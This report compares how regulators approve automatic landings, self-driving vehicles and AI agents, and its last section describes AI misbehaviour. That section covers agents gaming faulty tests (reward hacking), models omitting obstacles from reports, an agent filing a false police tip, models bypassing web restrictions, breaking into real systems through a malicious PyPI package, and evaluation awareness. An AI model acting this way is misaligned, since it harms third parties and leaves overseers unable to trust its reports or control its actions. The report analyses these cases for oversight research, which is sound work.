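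The ATSB's *Flight below lowest safe altitude involving Boeing 747, N416MC* (2017) describes a landing at Sydney that began much like the one at Munich. In August 2015 a Boeing 787 was landing automatically in good visibility when an Airbus A330 took off in front of the localizer antenna. The localizer signal shifted when the 787 was at about 100 feet. Its crew had not told air traffic control about the automatic landing either, but they knew the signal was unprotected. They disconnected the autopilot immediately and landed by hand. They also had about 70 feet more height to react than the Munich crew, so we cannot credit the better outcome to their preparation alone.

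Australia already had part of the remedy that the BFU proposed. Controllers there had to tell a pilot either that the critical area was unprotected or that low-visibility procedures were in force, but only if the pilot first announced an automatic landing.

The main incident in the ATSB report shows a different weakness. In February 2017, a Boeing 747 freighter approaching Sydney on autopilot descended about 1,000 feet below the correct path while still eight nautical miles from the runway, probably because a Boeing 787 waiting inside the critical area had distorted the glideslope signal. The captain noticed a failure warning and had the descent stopped, and the controller ordered a go-around. Two more 747s had similar trouble the following month, when Airbus A380s were near the same runway entrance.

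Low-visibility procedures would not have kept the critical area clear for the freighter. At Sydney, they applied when the cloud ceiling was 600 feet or lower or visibility was 2,000 metres or less, and they kept the area empty only once an arriving aircraft was within about four miles. All three 747s were further out. Checking that the procedures were in force would not have helped them, because the procedures did not protect the whole approach.

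### When 5G arrived near the runways

The disturbances at Munich and Sydney were brief, but in the United States, new mobile phone transmitters permanently changed the radio environment after the FAA had approved the aircraft.

A radio altimeter sends a weak signal, between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, towards the ground and measures the reflection. The neighbouring frequencies once carried only low-powered signals, mainly from satellites. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to powerful 5G transmitters, which can drown out the reflection or produce a false height. A false height is especially dangerous just before touchdown, because the autopilot uses the altimeter's reading to time the flare.

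The FAA issued a directive in December 2021 that allowed it to restrict landings by local notice. The American Association of Airport Executives told airports in its *Regulatory Alert* that aircraft could still land under these notices, but could land automatically only if the operator had an exemption called an alternative method of compliance. The FAA granted these exemptions after checking which altimeters stayed reliable in which aircraft and near which transmitters.

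If 5G service had begun on 5 January 2022, none of the 88 most affected airports would have been open to low-visibility landings. On 16 January the FAA cleared two altimeter models, which allowed an estimated 45% of the US commercial fleet to make such landings at up to 48 of those airports. The share reached 62% on 19 January, the day the service began, then 78% the next day and 90% by 27 January. The FAA cleared more altimeters as manufacturers' test results arrived. The wireless companies had also given it precise transmitter locations and agreed to buffer zones around 50 airports for six months.

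The aircraft model mattered as well as the altimeter, because other systems use the altimeter's height reading. On a Boeing 787, interference could stop the engines and brakes from switching to landing mode, so the FAA required extra precautions on wet or snowy runways. According to the US business aviation association, NBAA (2022), by February pilots could check an FAA map to see whether low-visibility landings were permitted for a chosen aircraft type, airport and runway.

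The FAA kept checking this joint approval, and the checking soon became a burden. The FAA's *Radio Altimeters and 5G C-Band Deployment* (2022), a slide presentation, reports that the agency was assessing 5,000 to 8,000 new antenna locations every month. Airport notices had risen from 1,289 in January to 2,747 by November. The FAA said the process would be "untenable" after July 2023, when it expected most of the companies' voluntary limits to end and 19 more companies to begin service.

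It is hard to tell how much danger the restrictions prevented. By October 2022 the FAA had reviewed 558 reports of altimeter trouble and classed about 99 as possible 5G interference. Most of those involved the altimeter display or nuisance alerts. This could mean the risk was small, or that the restrictions and buffer zones had worked.

### From local permission to a stronger altimeter

The FAA then moved towards a single equipment standard. In January 2023, its *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023) proposed to replace the 2021 directive. The proposal would still have restricted aircraft with tolerant altimeters to listed airports, but the final version in May dropped this condition, according to AAAE's *FAA Finalizes Deadlines for Airlines to Retrofit Airplane Altimeters* (2023). From July 2023, aircraft without tolerant altimeters were not allowed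 to land automatically anywhere in the 48 contiguous states. Airlines had to fit tolerant altimeters by February 2024.

A tolerant altimeter removes the need to check every airport, but only while surrounding signals stay within its design limits. Canada changed its limits on 1 July 2026 by ending the exclusion and protection zones around its airports. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026), published the day before, barred US-registered aircraft without tolerant altimeters from landing automatically in Canadian airspace. The FAA estimated that this affected about 1,000 aircraft, but it lacked current figures on how many had already been upgraded.

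In the United States, even the improved altimeters will soon be inadequate, because the FCC plans to open frequencies up to 4.14 gigahertz to new wireless services from 31 December 2030. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a final rule signed in July, requires US airliners and larger foreign airliners to have altimeters that tolerate more interference by 30 December 2030. Other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. The FAA puts the cost at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion, and the winners of the spectrum auction will fund rebates for US operators.

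The new altimeters must work 35 feet from a transmitter at full legal power. At that distance, the strongest permitted signal in the neighbouring band measures 0.4 on the FAA's decibel scale. The FAA's safety margin of 6 decibels, about four times the power, raises this to 6.4, and the altimeter must tolerate 9.5. The FAA used the worst case because it does not let good conditions at most airports offset a dangerous transmitter near one. It also does not plan to track the new transmitters airport by airport. Aircraft that miss the deadline will generally lose permission for automatic and other low-visibility landings throughout the contiguous states.

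The FAA has authority over aircraft and their operation, but not over the wireless companies' transmitters, so it had to match its altimeter standard to power and emission limits set by the FCC. Until the end of 2030, existing altimeters also depend on voluntary limits that the companies had promised to keep only until 1 January 2028. By mid-July 2026, AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon and 14 smaller licence holders had offered to extend those limits. If a company broke its promise, the FAA could restrict landings, but it could not order the company to turn down its transmitters.

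## How do road regulators approve a self-driving vehicle, its operating domain and its operator?

Road regulators approve a self-driving vehicle for kinds of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. They don't list streets individually, as a Category III approval can list runways, because a robotaxi may use hundreds of streets in a day, and their traffic and roadworks change by the hour. The developer describes the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). Regulators then decide how much of the ODD the vehicle may use, who may run the service and what the remote staff may do.

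These decisions now affect a sizeable industry. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### What goes into an ODD

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for driverless vehicles. Under it, a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and can require particular traffic or road features to be present or absent.

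ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard usually known by its number, 34503, provides a common vocabulary for describing an operating domain. It groups conditions under three headings. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, including traffic lights and lifting bridges, even though their state changes. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

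An ODD for an invented city robotaxi might look like this:

| Heading | Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones | A mapped area of 60 square kilometres, excluding the port |
| | Drivable area | Paved local and distributor roads with marked lanes and limits up to 50 km/h; no motorways |
| | Junctions | Intersections with or without traffic lights; single-lane roundabouts |
| | Structures | Bridges and underpasses; no railway level crossings |
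| | Temporary structures | Roadworks marked by cones and signs; none where a worker directs traffic by hand |
| Environment | Weather | −5 to 40°C; rain below 2.5 mm an hour, or up to 7.5 mm at no more than 30 km/h; no snow |
| | Particulates | Fog, smoke or dust only if visibility is at least 150 metres |
| | Illumination | Daylight; night on lit streets |
| | Connectivity | A data link to the operations centre, with no gap longer than ten seconds |
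| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians |
| | The vehicle | Top speed 50 km/h |

The rain entry gives a measurable limit of 2.5 mm an hour because ISO requires objective boundaries, and a developer and a city council might interpret "light rain" differently. The entry is also conditional, since the vehicle may drive in heavier rain if it slows down.

Under the standard, a general entry includes everything beneath it unless the developer excludes something. "Bridges" in the table therefore covers a lifting bridge, even if the developer never thought of one. Listing a zone likewise includes everything inside it. A developer that writes a short, general ODD is claiming that its system can handle more conditions, some of which it may not have tested.

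The standard mainly covers systems at levels 3 and 4 of the usual scale of driving automation. At level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must bring the vehicle to safety by itself. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

### How a vehicle leaves its ODD

While driving, the system compares the conditions around it with the ODD. ISO calls these conditions the current operational domain, and the conditions a vehicle will encounter in its service area the target operational domain. The target domain is often wider than the ODD. For example, a robotaxi's ODD may exclude snow even though the city it serves gets snow every January.

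Suppose that rain begins while the invented robotaxi is carrying a passenger:

1. Its sensors, or a weather feed, show the rain passing 2.5 mm an hour. The vehicle slows to 30 km/h, which ISO would call a degraded mode.
2. The system forecasts that the rain will pass 7.5 mm an hour in six minutes, before the trip ends.
3. It looks for a safe place to stop on the way, and tells the passenger and the operations centre.
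4. It pulls over and stops, reaching a minimal risk condition.

EU law defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to that state. Gentle braking stops a car travelling at 30 km/h in about four seconds and 17 metres, but finding a place to stop out of traffic may take minutes. The system therefore has to predict when it will reach the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), early enough to find such a place.

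A self-driving vehicle that stops in a live lane or outside a fire station creates a new hazard. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to describe how the vehicle will, where practicable, move a safe distance from active lanes, and which systems will keep it going until it can make a controlled stop.

A self-driving vehicle also should not stop at every doubtful reading. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, addresses brief positioning errors that make a vehicle seem to have left its operational design domain. The vehicle may carry on once the system confirms that it is still inside. If the system recognises damage or misuse, the vehicle must go directly to a minimal risk condition.

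The new UN rules for automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition", but its definition is still an open question in a British working paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The paper also raises the question of what should happen to the automated feature after the vehicle stops.

This process depends on the system measuring the right things. The hypothetical robotaxi will detect heavy rain because its developer set a limit for rainfall and gave it a way to measure it. If the developer never considered flooded underpasses, the robotaxi won't stop for one unless it detects the danger in some other way.

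### The developer writes the ODD, but a permit can narrow it

Under the ISO standard, the developer writes the ODD and can decide where to set its boundaries. Before deployment, the developer should compare the ODD with what the authorities and other users need. In California, too, the manufacturer identifies the ODD, and it must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it.

An authority can then allow less than the developer asked for. In set notation:

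permitted conditions = developer's ODD ∩ limits in the permit

If the hypothetical robotaxi's operational design domain includes lit streets at night but its permit allows service only until 10 pm, it may not carry passengers at midnight. A permit to drive in snow would not be useful, because the developer has not designed the system for snow. The strictest limit applies, as with the FAA's visibility limits for Category III landings.

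California requires road testing as well as a description. A manufacturer must test an ordinary car or van for at least 50,000 miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before deploying it. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), this applies at each phase, so a driverless service needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one. Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each phase.

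If a type of failure never occurs in 50,000 miles, the method used above for Category III landings gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of about one per 16,700 miles. That many miles can provide useful evidence about frequent failures, such as confusion at junctions, but almost none about deaths, since American drivers have roughly one fatality per 80 million miles.

The rule sets a total number of test miles for ordinary vehicles but no minimum for each condition in the ODD, so there may be little evidence for some conditions. If fog makes up 1% of the test miles, the manufacturer has 500 miles in fog. Completing them without a failure only shows that failures in fog are rarer than about one in 170 miles.

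The manufacturer must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It serves much the same purpose as the airworthiness case for a landing system, but California does not set numerical limits like the FAA's one in a million.

Once the DMV has granted the permit, the manufacturer needs approval before it:

- adds a new area or type of road;
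- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour;
- changes the days or hours of operation;
- removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather;
- adds a different vehicle model or changes the level of automation.

An amended application normally requires another 25,000 test miles. For changes to the remote staff, the manufacturer only has to notify the DMV within ten business days. Ordinary software updates aren't among the listed changes, so the manufacturer can release a new version of the driving software without an amended permit if it keeps to the same roads, speeds and hours. Such an update may change how the vehicle drives more than adding a new street would.

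### Four ways to divide the approval

The EU, Germany, Great Britain and California all examine the vehicle, but they divide the other decisions differently. The British column describes the permanent scheme, which is not yet fully in force.

| Who approves | EU rules | Germany | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | A national authority, using EU type-approval rules | The Federal Motor Transport Authority | The transport secretary | The manufacturer certifies that it meets federal standards; the DMV reviews the safety case |
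| The area | Left to member states | An authority chosen by the federal state | The government, through the vehicle authorisation and any passenger permit | The DMV, from the manufacturer's proposal |
| The company | Left to member states | No separate licence for automated driving, but the vehicle's keeper has legal duties | The government licenses the operator; passenger services can get a separate permit | The DMV permits the manufacturer; the Public Utilities Commission permits robotaxi companies |
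| Remote staff | No individual approval; the rules limit what they may do | No individual licence, but the law sets qualifications | The operator is responsible for them | The DMV sets qualification and training rules |

The EU's 2022 regulation covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. Under the regulation, authorities approve the driving system as part of a vehicle type. One of its recitals leaves member states free to regulate the vehicles' circulation in traffic and the safety of local transport services, so a type-approved shuttle may still need national or local permission before it can carry passengers.

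The EU has also capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations of each type a year, under its scheme for vehicles made in small series. The 2026 amendment adds the tests and safety requirements needed to lift this limit for valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. It also requires an operating manual that assigns every role needed for safe operation and includes a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting these requirements, even if another company runs the car park.

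Under the 2022 regulation, remote staff may start or switch off the driving system, request a safe stop, change the itinerary or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, they may request that the vehicle move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h. They may not drive the vehicle, and the system must keep control throughout.

A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act set up three steps. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit for the vehicle, an authority designated by the federal state approves a defined operating area, and the vehicle is then registered. The second step directly addresses the difference between an operational design domain (ODD) and a real place, because someone with local knowledge has to decide whether the federally approved vehicle suits the streets in that area.

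German law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it suggests. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. When it does, the supervisor has to contact the passengers. An implementing ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and training on the system.

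**Great Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", often the developer, responsible for how a vehicle drives. For journeys with no human driver, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Companies that carry passengers can apply for a separate permit, which for taxi-like services also requires the local licensing authority's consent.

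Most of the Act has not taken effect yet. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), published in March, gives late 2027 as the date for the remaining provisions. Until then, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver. An application describes the vehicle, its ODD, the deployment area, the organisations involved, maintenance and any remote operations. Officials assess the operator's documents and visit to see whether its staff follow them. Remote assistance must be limited to advice, and the operator must show what happens if the communications link is slow or fails.

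If the application succeeds, the government issues a vehicle special order with safety conditions "tailored to each deployment". Of the four regimes, this process is the closest to the C060 paragraph in an airline's operations specifications, because officials examine the vehicle, its operating domain and its operator together and can attach conditions to the combination. This may be easier for a few pilot projects than for a national industry.

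**California.** The DMV deals mainly with the manufacturer, which under state law can be a company that installs driving technology in someone else's cars. Local authorities must receive written notice of the ODD, the roads, the start date and the hours, but the DMV's rules do not require their consent. Robotaxi companies have separate obligations to the Public Utilities Commission, and the 2026 rules did not change those obligations, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

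In an emergency, local officials can send a message marking off an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The area where a robotaxi may drive can therefore shrink during a trip, regardless of its ODD.

California also allows remote driving. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the system information, advice or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. The safety case for a driverless vehicle must explain what prompts a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delay in their connection to the vehicle. These requirements cover describing remote staff's duties and training them, not how well they perform.

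### The UN regulation

A vehicle maker that wants to sell in several countries faces several sets of technical rules. To reduce this problem, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted on 24 June 2026 for a common regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185.

The regulation is not yet in force. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the relevant treaty's 62 parties object. Without those objections, it would enter into force at the end of January 2027. That many objections seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June and, as CTV News reports, every party that voted supported the regulation.

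The 1958 treaty provides for mutual recognition, so a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without another technical approval. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it. They voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, so a company will still need whatever approvals those countries require.

According to UN News (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The EU's regulation more specifically treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the system's operational design domain (ODD). A system could meet that standard on quiet suburban streets but not downtown.

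The UN regulation covers vehicle approval but does not license the companies that run the vehicles. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials raise the possibility of approving the driving system separately as a component, as regulators already do with tyres and lights. They note that this could avoid repeating the same audit for every vehicle, but warn that suppliers might withhold information from vehicle makers and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

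### How California withdrew Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Pulling over was a minimal risk manoeuvre. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic would usually be sensible. Here the vehicle was already in the safest state available, and moving made the woman's injuries worse.

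The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately, mainly because it found the vehicles unsafe for public operation and concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended with the initial stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise initially said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

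The suspension did not cover Cruise's permit to test with safety drivers, so the DMV in effect still approved the vehicle with a person at the wheel but not without one. Cruise itself soon paused all its driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV had already tried a milder measure after a Cruise vehicle collided with a fire engine in August 2023. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules explicitly allow the DMV to impose such limits. It can reduce the number of vehicles, the hours or the ODD, or require a person in each vehicle, and it must lift the restriction once satisfied that the company has fixed the problem. Misrepresenting safety information remains a ground for immediate suspension.

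The Cruise case supports examining the company as well as the vehicle, because the regulator depended on Cruise to find out what its vehicle had done. The ODD was not obviously the problem, since a San Francisco robotaxi has to expect pedestrians on city streets at night. The 2026 rules require the manufacturer to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. The seconds after the collision would matter more in a case like this one, and the rules also let the DMV ask for video and other records of an incident.

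### A blackout inside the ODD

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped at some of the junctions where the lights were out and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Dark traffic lights were inside Waymo's nominal ODD. The company explained three days later that it had designed its vehicles to treat them as four-way stops, as California law requires of human drivers. It said the vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But vehicles sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up and some vehicles waited in the road for a reply.

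Each part of this arrangement was reasonable. An occasional request for confirmation is a cautious way to handle an unusual junction, and a team that answers promptly on most days could look adequate in an application. The problem arose because many vehicles faced the same unusual junctions at once. An ODD that listed "traffic lights not working" would not necessarily have revealed this problem, since ISO's attributes describe one vehicle's surroundings and exclude the dispatcher's role.

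Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests for remote help in the next blackout. A regulator conducting a joint approval could have addressed this weakness earlier by asking how many vehicles the remote team could help at once and what the rest would do while they waited. British officials have since suggested that the UN group consider requirements for how a system should perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

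### What if nobody thought to list it?

The blackout suggests a wider objection, which is that an ODD lists only conditions somebody thought of in advance, so it may leave out the one that causes the next accident. The people who write the ODD also design the tests and the monitoring, so anything they overlook can be missing from all three.

According to the ISO standard, no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a vehicle may meet, and developers should provide fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. They should also test the system at the edges of the ODD and outside it, and add new attributes to the ODD as they learn more. This is sound advice, but a fallback helps only if something triggers it. Developers can test a vehicle in heavier rain than its ODD allows because they already know that rain matters.

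One possible remedy is to reverse the default, so that the vehicle treats anything unfamiliar as outside its ODD and stops. That would catch some omissions, but it would also cause many more stops, and a whole fleet could stop at once, as happened in San Francisco. It would not help against dangers the system cannot detect, such as the distorted beam at Munich.

Regulators mostly answer the objection by asking how the company will find and correct its omissions. California's safety case may describe how the manufacturer's testing covers "unknown unsafe" scenarios, meaning dangerous situations it has not yet identified. The UN regulation goes further. It relies more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In British pilots,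 the operator must give an initial report of a serious occurrence within 24 hours of learning about it, and a fuller one within 30 days.

Engineers are also looking for warning signs of a crash that don't depend on having listed its cause. A European Commission presentation summarised on GlobalAutoRegs tested two simple measures, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time before a collision at current speeds. The researchers used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large study of American human drivers. Distance scored 0.88 and time to collision 0.83 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

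A company could use such measures to notice that its vehicles were having close calls at one junction before anyone knew why. But the measures would miss some problems. A robotaxi waiting at a traffic light that has gone out keeps a safe distance from other cars, so it might score very well on both measures while traffic builds up behind it. California's 2026 rules partly address this by requiring quarterly reports of vehicles that become immobilised.

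Another approach is to build systems that need less advance description of their surroundings. A Japanese paper for the UN group discusses "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Such systems may respond more flexibly and rely less on detailed maps, but the paper warns that it is harder to see how they reach decisions and to reproduce their failures. A better system of this kind could handle more unlisted conditions, but it could also be harder for investigators to find the conditions it can't handle.

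Monitoring and reporting can reveal what an ODD left out, but the first failure may still happen on a public road.

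## Do tests of an AI model predict how an agent built on it will behave?

Tests of a model partly predict how an agent built on it will behave, but they can be badly wrong about how often the agent will break a rule. Changing the model's memory, one sentence of its instructions, or the work it sees from other agents may make it score far higher or cheat far more often. But some models behave consistently well or consistently badly across settings, so a model's test record is still useful.

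An aircraft's airworthiness case holds for every airline that operates within its conditions. Similarly, a regulator could approve an AI model once for all operators only if the model's test results held across their harnesses and environments.

Even if tests of a model don't predict how an agent built on it will behave, that alone doesn't justify joint approval. The environment might matter, but less than the choice of model. It might also matter a great deal in ways that nobody can measure before the agent starts work, in which case examining the deployment in advance would add little.

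### Changing the harness

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar turn-based games. An agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, uses two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

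ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives these results for one model at three settings of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, costing $48,090 | 98.4%, costing $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, costing $40,705 | 99.9%, costing $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, costing $26,098 | 98.6%, costing $17,332 |

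More effort added 24 points with the standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. The gap between harnesses remained in the next version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard harness in November and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

These scores measure ability, not good behaviour, but they matter to a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. A tester using a plain harness could report that the model can't do a dangerous task, and an operator could then use a better memory system to build an agent that does it.

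A harness can also change how honestly an agent reports its work. In two of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. An operator that runs the same model in its own harness without similar instructions may not get that benefit.

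### What the other agents are doing

Operators often run several agents that can read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how this affects rule-breaking in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Each agent was told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if it could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

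Agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence was true and left the rule against cheating in place, so someone checking the instructions for safety could easily have passed over it.

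Other agents' behaviour had a larger effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

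Models differed in how much a bad example increased their cheating. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated, a difference that could be due to chance with 78 agents in each group. With one accepted cheat, the rates rose to 86% and 58%. A test without the bad example would have made gpt-4.1 look at least as trustworthy as gpt-5.6-terra, even though the example influenced it much more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

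The effect could also outlast the task. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of new problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent had seen an empty record. How much one bad example affects later tasks may therefore depend on whether the harness clears the conversation between tasks.

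Vaid measured these rates on programming problems with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Even in this setting, the results for one problem did not always hold for another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, against 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A bank could not use these figures to estimate how often its own agents would cheat, but it could learn from them that testing one agent by itself is not enough.

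### Access to real systems

Access to real systems can change the consequences of an agent's behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

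According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the agent to log in, open accounts, buy anything, type in personal data or send anything destructive. It had not forbidden submitting forms. Like an operational design domain (ODD), the list covered only what its writers had thought of.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about it, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone to investigators, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

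The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026).

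More serious incidents earlier in the year let Anthropic study how the environment affects behaviour. Four Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

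Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points partway through these incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead with the attack much less often. The researchers changed different things in the two cases, which limits the comparison, but the results suggest that a warning sign in the environment may restrain one model and not another.

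A test of a bare model can also overstate the danger of a finished product. The models in these incidents ran without the safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident after deliberately giving agents internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of one test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If every run carried the same risk, an evaluator who did only five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions ((34/43)^5).

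### When the model suspects a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use because it can pick up signs of a test in the material it reads, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An autopilot, by contrast, flies the same approach whether or not an FAA inspector is in the cockpit. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

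Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic counted the audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. This narrower measure gave 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model changed its behaviour that often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that neither the size nor the direction of the effect is clear from Anthropic's published results.

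The possible error is large. Suppose that an invented model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will observe:

0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.4%

In a deployment where the model never suspects a test, the rate will be 25 times as high as in testing. This is close to the worst case, since a model could notice a test without changing its behavior.

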